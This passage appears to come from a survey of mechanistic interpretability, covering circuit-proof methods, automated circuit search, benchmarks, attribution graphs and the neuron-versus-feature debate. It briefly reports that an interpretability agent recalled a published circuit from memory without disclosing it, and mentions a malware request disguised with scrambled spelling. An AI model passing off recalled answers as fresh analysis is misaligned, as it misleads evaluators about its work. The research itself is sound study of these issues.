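A later study tried to settle the question by proving the networks' accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) had introduced this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they trained small transformers to find the largest of several numbers. With four numbers and 64 possible values for each, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works.

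A compact proof uses an explanation to cover many inputs together. For example, if a head always attends mostly to the largest number and copies it, bounds on the attention and the copying together guarantee the right answer for a whole class of inputs. The proof bounds everything the explanation leaves out by its worst case, so a bad explanation can weaken the guarantee but never make it false. In causal scrubbing, by contrast, errors can cancel and raise the score.

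Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle to scaling is noise with no apparent structure. Each noise term may be small, but the proof has to allow for all of them favouring the wrong answer at once, and these allowances grow with every step. The proofs certify performance, not a unique mechanism, so two different explanations could both yield good bounds.

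*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024) applied the method to the dispute over card shuffles. It found additional structure that brings the representation and coset accounts closer together, and turned the combined explanation into a proof. The proof took about a third as long as checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks. The study could not obtain a useful bound from either earlier explanation alone. This shows that both had left out something the proof needed, but it doesn't refute them, since a true but incomplete account can also fail to give a bound. The new explanation is also incomplete for the networks where the bound was weaker.

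*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations: An Axiomatic Approach* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) requires an interpretation to satisfy a set of axioms, each within a stated error, but gives up worst-case guarantees. The interpretation's intermediate values must match the network's, both when the steps run in sequence and when each step is tested separately. Testing the steps separately can reveal an error that a later step hides. Replacing parts of the network with the interpretation's versions must also leave the output almost unchanged.

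They applied the axioms to modular addition and to a transformer that decides whether simple logical formulas can be true. The results hold for the kind of input tested, within the stated errors, so they don't rule out rare failures. The method also requires an explicit translation between activations and meanings at every step. For IOI, that would mean specifying exactly how each signal is encoded and what the MLPs do to it, and the original study does neither.

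## Automated circuit search and tests on models with known circuits

Every test of an algorithm starts from a hypothesis, and finding one by hand takes many rounds of patching. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated this patching with an algorithm called Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC).

### Pruning one edge at a time

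ACDC takes a set of prompts that show the behaviour, a set of corrupted prompts, and a threshold τ. It begins with the whole graph and works back from the output:

1. Go to the node closest to the output that has not yet had its turn.
2. Pick an edge into that node and replace what it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt. Any edge that an earlier step removed stays corrupted.
3. Compare the output with the full model's, using the KL divergence. If removing the edge raised the divergence by less than τ, leave it out for good. Otherwise, restore it.
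4. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move on to the next node, until none are left.

A higher τ generally gives a smaller circuit. On the task of completing a span of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. ACDC did less well on IOI. It missed the Negative Name Mover Heads when it used the logit difference as its metric, and with the KL divergence it found them only at very small values of τ.

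ACDC can also miss backup components. If either of two components is enough for the behaviour, as in the OR gate, it removes whichever it tests first and keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues found one task where the testing order changed the result. The threshold limits how much each removal can raise the divergence, but not the total increase. At a threshold of 0.01, a thousand removals that each add just under 0.01 would raise the divergence by almost 10.

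The main drawback is cost, since each edge that ACDC tests requires another run of the model on all the prompts.

### Estimating every patch at once

Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching, which replaces these runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied it to edges in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* and called the result edge attribution patching (EAP).

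Let L(e) be the metric when an edge carries the activation e and everything before it runs as normal. Patching the edge measures L(e_corrupt) − L(e_clean). Near e_clean, the function L is close to its tangent, so a first-order Taylor expansion gives

L(e_corrupt) ≈ L(e_clean) + (e_corrupt − e_clean) · (gradient of L at e_clean)

and the estimated effect of the patch is

score = (e_corrupt − e_clean) · (gradient of L at e_clean)

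EAP needs three passes through the model, however many edges there are. A clean run and a corrupted run provide the activations for every edge, and one backward pass, the calculation used in training to compute gradients, provides all the gradients. EAP then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

The estimate fails when the function is flat at the clean activation but not further away. Suppose an edge carries a number e straight from the input, and the output is the smaller of e and 1. On the clean input e is 3, and on the corrupted input it is 0. Patching lowers the output from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. But a small change at e = 3 doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero, the score is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0, and EAP would discard the edge even though it controls the output.

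This happens to every edge when the metric is the KL divergence from the unpatched model. On the clean run that divergence is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used metrics such as the logit difference.

Even then, the estimates were rough. On a Python documentation-completion task, EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variance in the real effects of patching and made edges look about twice as important as they were. Yet EAP matched the published circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first to remove most of the graph, then ACDC on the rest.

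### Integrated gradients and learned masks

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, repaired the flat-gradient failure with integrated gradients, a technique from earlier work on which input words matter to a model. Their method, EAP-IG, takes the gradient at several points between the corrupted input and the clean one, and averages them:

score = (e_corrupt − e_clean) · (average gradient at m points along the way)

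With m = 5 in the example, the points are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the score is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. More points would bring the estimate closer to the true effect of −1. In a language model, the intermediate inputs are blends of the two sentences' token encodings. The KL divergence has a usable gradient on these blends, so EAP-IG can use it as a metric.

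Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, and the gap was largest on subject–verb agreement, where EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. On IOI, circuits from both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when the methods used the logit difference, while circuits chosen by real patching soon passed 0.8. EAP-IG's advantage seems to come from ranking the few most important edges more accurately. Its estimates of the size of patching effects were not consistently better than EAP's.

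All these methods judge edges one at a time. Edge pruning, from Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, adjusts them all together. It gives each edge a number z between 0 and 1 and leaves the model's own weights alone. Each node then receives a blend from every earlier node:

input from one edge = z × (current activation) + (1 − z) × (corrupted activation)

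Gradient descent adjusts the z values to keep the output close to the full model's while a penalty pushes most of them towards 0. The method then keeps the edges whose z is above a cut-off and removes the rest.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the methods on IOI using 30 sentence templates, with each method removing about 96.6% of the edges. The divergence measures how far the circuit's output is from the full model's, so lower is better. If the model gives one name all the probability and the circuit splits it evenly between the two names, the divergence is 0.69.

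| Method | Time, 200 examples | Divergence | Time, 100,000 examples | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | 0.92 | Too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 21 seconds | 3.47 | 3.4 hours | 3.78 |
| Edge pruning | 46 minutes | 0.25 | 51 minutes | 0.20 |

Edge pruning's time barely rises because the researchers kept the number of training steps fixed. They also ran it on CodeLlama-13B, a model with 3.9 million edges. When the prompt included worked examples, a circuit of 1,464 edges evaluated logical expressions with 87.25% accuracy, compared with 89.25% for the full model. The search used 32 high-end GPUs. The researchers examined only a small part of the circuit because one with that many edges is still very hard to interpret.

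### A finding or a hypothesis

A search identifies edges but not what each one does. Conmy and colleagues describe their aim as "finding rather than verifying an outline of an algorithm". Even the claim that these edges make up the circuit needs more evidence than the search provides. A working method that searches for faithful subgraphs will return one with a high faithfulness score, so the score mainly shows that the search succeeded and is not an independent test of the circuit.

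Conmy and colleagues checked for this by running searches on a network with its weights reset, which should contain no circuit for the task. All the methods did better on the trained network. However, two older methods adapted for comparison could also improve their scores on the reset network, which suggests they are more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

Bhaskar and colleagues point out that earlier studies scored circuits on the same examples used to find them. For their own tests, they set aside separate sentences, more than 36,000 for IOI. But as with the original IOI score, these sentences come from the same templates as the search examples, and the metric and type of ablation are also the same.

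*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a single program to prune GPT-2 small's graph, rewarding small circuits that stay above a faithfulness target. Khadka trained the program on variants of three tasks, including IOI, and then applied it to seven new behaviours. Because the reward depends on faithfulness, a high faithfulness score could be an artefact of the training. Khadka therefore also checked whether each circuit contained the components that earlier researchers had identified, whether the behaviour survived without the circuit, and whether a random subgraph of the same size would do as well.

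Across the six new behaviours with published components, the circuits contained 42 of the 44 components. This is limited evidence that the circuits are right, because the check doesn't count how many other components they contain. The circuits had between 480 and 1,175 edges, and GPT-2 small has only 156 heads and MLPs, so a circuit that size could include them all. Hanna and colleagues had also found that EAP's circuits could share most of their components with a known circuit and still be unfaithful.

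Removing a circuit from the model reduced faithfulness to between −0.05 and 0.04, where 0 is the score with every edge cut, so the behaviours depended on something in the circuits. But a circuit could pass this check even if only one of its edges were indispensable, such as the one from the input to the first MLP.

The random subgraphs all scored 0.00, but they are a weak baseline. Khadka also compared the learned program's circuits with circuits made from the same number of EAP-IG's top-ranked edges. The program's circuits were at least as faithful on nine of ten behaviours. Between 30% and 50% of their edges ranked too low to be in the EAP-IG circuits, and deleting those edges lowered faithfulness in nine of the ten cases. This is better evidence than the random baseline that the program had learned something about which edges matter. However, it did not find the smallest circuits. At a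 faithfulness of about 0.9 or more, its IOI circuit had 1,123 edges and ACDC's had 211.

### Networks built around a known circuit

Matching a published circuit is an imperfect test of a search method because the published circuit may be wrong. Conmy and colleagues say their own reference circuits probably include unnecessary edges and lack some important ones. The alternative is to test the method on a network built to contain a known circuit.

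*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler of the same name that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer. One program reverses a list, and another computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Edge pruning recovered the circuits for both programs perfectly. ACDC recovered them at every threshold when it replaced activations with zero, but did poorly when it used activations from corrupted inputs, which researchers usually prefer for trained models.

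Compiled networks look little like trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they never store several features in overlapping directions, as trained networks are thought to do. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained networks to contain a chosen circuit. They assigned each step of a known algorithm to particular components of a new transformer, then trained it towards three goals:

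- The network gives the right answer.
- When an assigned component takes its activation from another input, the output changes as the algorithm predicts.
- When any other component does the same, the answer stays the same.

Gupta and colleagues added the last requirement to an existing method. Without it, the unassigned components could perform part of the computation, and the circuit treated as ground truth would be wrong. Of the 86 models in the collection, 85 implement programs written for Tracr, and one implements a simplified version of the IOI circuit in six layers of four heads each.

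Gupta and colleagues compared five search methods on 16 of these models. ACDC clearly beat an older method that selects whole nodes, EAP-IG was competitive with ACDC, and plain EAP did badly. Syed and colleagues had ranked EAP above ACDC, but they scored the methods against circuits that researchers had found by hand. The two studies also used different tasks, so the choice of reference circuits may not be the only reason their rankings differ.

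These networks still differ from naturally trained ones, though less than Tracr's do. Their weights are distributed much more like those of natural networks, and their accuracy responds to ablation in a more similar way. But each network performs only one task, which leaves too few features for much overlap, and training has made everything outside the circuit irrelevant to the answer. Real models have backup heads, heads that oppose the answer, and many components that each contribute a little, and these cause much of the difficulty in finding circuits.

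The best reply is that a method should at least work where the circuit is known. *Tracr* recommends compiled models for calibrating and improving methods, not as substitutes for language models. As with IOI, failure would then be stronger evidence against a method than success would be for it. But even failure can be hard to interpret. ACDC failed on the compiled programs with one type of ablation but not with another, and the failure may have had more to do with the artificial network than with the search.

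Bayat Makou and colleagues instead trained small transformers in which one cue means "copy the token that followed this one earlier" and another means "ignore the text and answer from a memorised list", without specifying which components should carry out each rule. In six trained models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. The researchers' ACDC-based procedure then found circuits that differed in both their edges and their function, so it can detect two mechanisms when they exist. However, there is no complete list of correct edges to score it against.

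### A shared benchmark

*MIB* uses a model with a known IOI circuit and four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Researchers submit their circuits for scoring on a private test set. For IOI, this set uses names and objects that are not in the public data.

The benchmark scores a search method over many circuit sizes instead of judging one circuit. It plots faithfulness against the share of edges in the circuit and calculates two areas:

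CPR = area under the faithfulness curve

CMD = area between the curve and 1

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that do the task well. CMD, the circuit–model distance, is lower for circuits that behave like the model, and 0 is perfect. Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.5 when they contain less than 20% of the edges and 1 when they contain more. Its CPR is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9, and its CMD is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1. If the smaller circuits had a faithfulness of 1.5 instead, CPR would rise to 1.1 but CMD would still be 0.1.

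For the model with a known circuit, *MIB* reports the chance that a randomly chosen edge from the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 on average. These are some of the IOI results:

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Known circuit: chance of correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Real patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
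| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

Real patching, which EAP approximates, was the best method on GPT-2 small but one of the worst elsewhere. It did worse than guessing on the known circuit. *MIB* suggests that patching did poorly because it is so slow that it was run on fewer examples, and because the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. EAP-IG with blended inputs had the best average across tasks. Seth and colleagues made EAP-IG the recommended default in CircuitKIT in 2026, although its scores can vary between samples of the same task.

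Small differences in CMD deserve caution. A method whose circuits were useless below 2% of the edges and perfect above that would score 0.02, matching the best result on GPT-2 small. But 2% of that model's edges is about 650, three times the size of the IOI circuit that ACDC found in Khadka's comparison. The score is therefore least sensitive to the small circuits that people have the best chance of understanding.

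*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reports the results of an open competition on *MIB*, in which three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. One team averaged the scores of four methods and got a CPR of 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. A CPR that far above 1 means that the circuits leave out components that work against the answer. Another team recalculated edge scores on resampled data and dropped edges whose effect kept changing between helpful and harmful. Its CMD was 0.02 or lower on IOI in three of the four models, but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama, where EAP-IG scored 0.14. A third team scored whole paths. Its CMD was 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small, the usual test case, but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen.

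*MIB* also tests methods that look for a single variable inside a model. Distributed alignment search did best overall, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. For the carried digit in addition, even the best layer in Llama gave the predicted answer only 65% of the time. The methods may have missed the variable, or the model may not add by carrying digits.

### AI agents that explain circuits

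Researchers have begun to use AI agents to explain the components that a circuit search finds. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1, a language model that Anthropic released in 2025. The agent receives a circuit that people have already found and studies one component at a time. It reads attention patterns, logit lens results and patching results, writes three to five hypotheses, and chooses its next experiments. It can also write its own prompts. For one IOI head, it replaced the people in its prompts with companies to test whether the head responds to grammatical roles in general. A final step groups components with similar roles.

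The researchers tested the agent on six published circuit analyses and had GPT-5 judge which human explanation each of the agent's explanations matched. The agent averaged 14 tool calls per component, and its explanations often agreed with the published ones. A simpler system, in which the same model received a fixed set of results and answered in a single step, also often agreed with them. Either the agent's extra experiments added little, or comparing final explanations can't show what they added.

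Some disagreements came from errors in the published account. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that rejected the label would have lost marks for a reasonable conclusion.

Agreement with a published circuit can be just as misleading. It is weak evidence that an agent can analyse a circuit, because the agent may have recalled or guessed the answer. When the researchers asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results, it recited the groups, their roles and the head numbers. It was nearly right, but it added two heads to the Duplicate Token group that Wang and colleagues had not included. During the actual analysis, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations avoided the published terms, so a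 reader of the output would have had little reason to suspect that it already knew the circuit. For at least one other task, the model could guess a plausible mechanism without running any experiments.

To test how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy on IOI hardly changed until the shuffled results made up about 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. Memory alone therefore can't explain the agent's performance. Before the drop, the agent may have been filling gaps from memory, or it may still have been able to detect the pattern despite the noise. Newer models may analyse the results better, but they are at least as likely to have seen the IOI circuit in training. New networks made with Gupta and colleagues' method would be a cleaner test, since the roles could go to randomly chosen heads that no publication has described.

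*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* proposes a way to evaluate how an agent groups the heads in a circuit without comparing its groups to a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The researchers swapped every pair of heads in a circuit and checked whether heads in the same group were more interchangeable than heads in different groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published IOI groups scored 0.21, the agent's groups averaged 0.03, and random groups averaged −0.28. The measure can show that a set of heads belongs together, but not that the agent has described their job correctly.

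## Attribution graphs and their validation by intervention

The IOI circuit uses attention heads as its nodes, but single heads and neurons often have several unrelated functions. The usual explanation for neurons is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons. Many researchers therefore switched to circuits whose nodes are learned features.

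### From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

Marks and colleagues took the first step in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) by building causal graphs from sparse autoencoder features. These features describe the activations at one point in a model, but not how the model computed them. Because an MLP is nonlinear, the effect of a feature before it on a feature after it depends on everything else that is active.

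A transcoder also has sparse features, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. It can therefore replace the MLP, and one feature's effect on the input to a later one can then be calculated by multiplying and adding. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) combined autoencoders and transcoders in this way and applied them to IOI in GPT-2 small.

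Replacing a model's activations with reconstructions from learned features makes its predictions worse. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into the residual stream usually made a model predict text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Predictions may get even worse in circuit analysis, which needs features at several layers.

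### How circuit tracing works

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the best-known method of this kind in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

They begin by training a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

features of layer k = JumpReLU(encoder × residual stream at layer k)

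predicted MLP output at layer m = sum over layers k ≤ m of (decoder from k to m × features of layer k)

JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the prediction error and penalises active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and a normalised error of 21.7%.

Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of test cases. The test excluded easy tokens by using only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

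A replacement model whose output differs from the original's half the time can't explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, then fix the attention patterns and normalisation scales at the values from that run. They also add back the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction as an error node, which nobody can interpret. These corrections guarantee that the local model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

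The attribution graph for the prompt has four kinds of node: the tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. With attention and normalisation fixed, each edge has a simple value:

contribution of a source to a target = activity of the source × weight between them

Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature. A "Dallas" feature has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.2 to the same feature, and an error node contributes 0.4. The input to "say Austin" is then (4 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.2) + 0.4 = 3. Two thirds of it comes from "Texas". The graph doesn't show what produced the error node's 0.4, because error nodes have no incoming edges.

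The attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To prune it, the researchers estimate each node's influence on the output. They multiply the relative strengths of the edges along each path from the node to the output, then add up the products. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total influence, which removes roughly nine nodes in ten. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain.

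The last step is to label the features and group similar ones by hand. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three as one. Grouping is hard to avoid because the features are often too specific. For example, Haiku completed twelve prompts with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve.

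A researcher's expectations can also influence how features are labelled and grouped. For the addition task, researchers could check each feature on every pair of two-digit numbers, yet they had mislabelled several features when relying on example texts alone. A readable label also doesn't show that a feature matters, because *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar interpretability scores for features from trained and untrained models.

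### Testing a graph on the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change the features' activity inside that model and compare the effects with the graph's predictions.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) did this for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might reach this answer in two steps, by identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving its capital, or through a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both routes. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while "capital" features activated a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both then promoted "Austin". The researchers fixed their labels and groups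 before intervening.

| Intervention | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" does not | As predicted; the model names other state capitals |
| Inhibit "capital" | "say a capital" weakens, "Texas" does not | As predicted |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | The answer is no longer a capital | As predicted |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The answer becomes "Sacramento" | As predicted |

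The last test substituted "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is the most persuasive of the four tests because the expected result was a specific new answer. If the model had relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, changing the state would not have produced "Sacramento".

Some of the other agreement is automatic, because the method holds the MLP outputs at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effect of one feature on another within that range has to match the graph. If feature A excites feature B and B excites feature C, inhibiting A weakens B almost by construction, and the test is whether C weakens too. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

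The interventions are also blunt. To inhibit a feature, the researchers usually set it to a negative multiple of its normal value, because setting it to zero often has too little effect on the answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, they typically tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Such tests can confirm that a route exists and which way it pushes the answer, but they can't show how much Haiku's answer normally depends on the two-step route and how much on the shortcut.

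Some results are less tidy than the one for Dallas. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one route estimates the size of the sum and another works out its last digit. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91.

A graph can also contradict what researchers expected. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and it ended the second with "rabbit". They had expected the model to find a rhyme only when it reached the last word. But the graph included features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the second line began. Changing these features altered the last word only when the researchers did it at the line break. In 25 other poems, injecting a planned word made the line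 end with that word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Haiku does not always plan or because the transcoder lacked the right features.

### How well the graphs fit

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is subjective, and their published cases come from the successes. They say that even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

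On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues also ablated every feature in the 18-layer model's graphs and compared the effect on later features with the influence that the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, though some of this agreement is probably automatic for the reason above. They then perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so a graph is more reliable for short steps than for long chains.

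Cross-layer features may hide steps in the model's computation. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer had a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, along with "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features that reinforced each other. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The simpler graph is much easier to read, but if the original model does build up its answer through the longer chain, that graph misrepresents the mechanism.

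### Why heads attend where they do

The largest omission is attention. Because the method copies the attention patterns from the original run, a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why a head attended to a particular position. Ameisen and colleagues give the example prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" promotes this answer. It leaves out the induction step, which matches the two occurrences of "Aunt".

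For IOI, such a graph could show "Mary" passing to the output, but it would leave out the most important part, which is how the S-Inhibition Heads steer the Name Mover Heads away from "John". The follow-up interventions in *Circuit Tracing* also keep the attention patterns fixed, so they can't reveal this omission.

Two other omissions matter on particular prompts. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, almost all the nodes on those words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why Haiku refused. The graphs also show only active features, although the answer can depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default and suppressed by familiar names. The researchers found these features by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented Michael Batkin.

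Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention patterns. If a query and a key are each a sum of features, their dot product is a sum over pairs:

(q₁ + q₂) · (k₁ + k₂) = q₁·k₁ + q₁·k₂ + q₂·k₁ + q₂·k₂

Each pair of features raises or lowers the attention by a definite amount, but a hundred features on each side make 10,000 pairs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* uses a different method, ACC++, which looks for the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend from one token to another. ACC++ uses a single run of the model and needs neither a replacement model nor patching.

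Other groups can now check such results using software Anthropic released to produce attribution graphs for popular open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Neuronpedia, which hosts the graphs online, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. Training a transcoder still takes substantial compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 3,800 hours on a high-end GPU for a model with 9 billion parameters.

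### The case for neurons

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in late 2026 that much of this machinery is unnecessary. In his October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata withdraws evidence for superposition that he had helped find. In 2019, he and Chris Olah had found a car feature in an image model that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

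He attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's role grows outwards from an original concept. The texts that such a neuron detects look unrelated unless the reader knows this history. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, and both can be strong in such models. He warns that the figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job.

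In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has many alternative MLPs, or experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and found that most neurons have a single or dominant role.

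AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three main ways:

- **Detection:** A judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation:** A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Using the predictions in place of the real values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.
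- **Synthesis:** A model wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Detection against random text is the easiest of these tests to pass, because a description such as "baseball" would do well even if the neuron responded only to pitchers. Simulation is more demanding because it measures the effect on the model, but it covers only strong activations. Synthesis shows that the description names something that excites the neuron, but it doesn't rule out that other things excite it too.

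Bolukbasi and colleagues found that people saw patterns in random directions in BERT about as often as in neurons, which raises the question of whether neurons differ from other directions. Tigges and colleagues therefore include random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute. The 95% accuracy can't answer this question, because it compares different texts for the same neuron rather than neurons with other directions.

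### Responses to the neuron results

The strongest challenge concerns scale. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Haiku's transcoder used about 235 features per token. The transcoder reproduced the MLPs much less accurately, so the counts are not directly comparable, but they show how much larger a complete graph of neurons could be.

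The same post questions the 92.2% figure. Each layer of Goodfire's model also has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. If its neurons are counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai has not tested whether the same is true of Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

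testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the choice of prompts also matters, since one purpose of interpretability is to explain unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Nobody outside the leading laboratories can check whether the results hold for their closed models.

Other work supports parts of Goodfire's case. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons write as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the evangelist John, and adds "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. For a graph of a single prompt, such overlap matters more than whether a neuron has other functions elsewhere. In *Returning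 to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they found that neurons could steer a model about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

The two positions may also apply to different parts of a model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, which needs compression much more, but not in the neurons, where it would cause too much interference. If so, neurons could serve as graph nodes, but the residual stream would still need to be decomposed.

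Whether neurons make good circuits is a separate question from whether each neuron has a good description. Ameisen and colleagues set weak neuron activations to zero and found that transcoder features still did much better than neurons on their measures. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, instead found that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and built a circuit-tracing method on neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tests small groups of neurons by removing them and by removing everything else in the same MLP layers. In one case, the researchers removed all the MLP computation in six layers except for six neurons and four others that are always on, and the prediction largely survived, with a median KL divergence of 0.053. For many other prompts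 they found no such group, perhaps because the search missed the right neurons or because the model spreads those computations over too many of them.

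## Chance, instability and rival circuits

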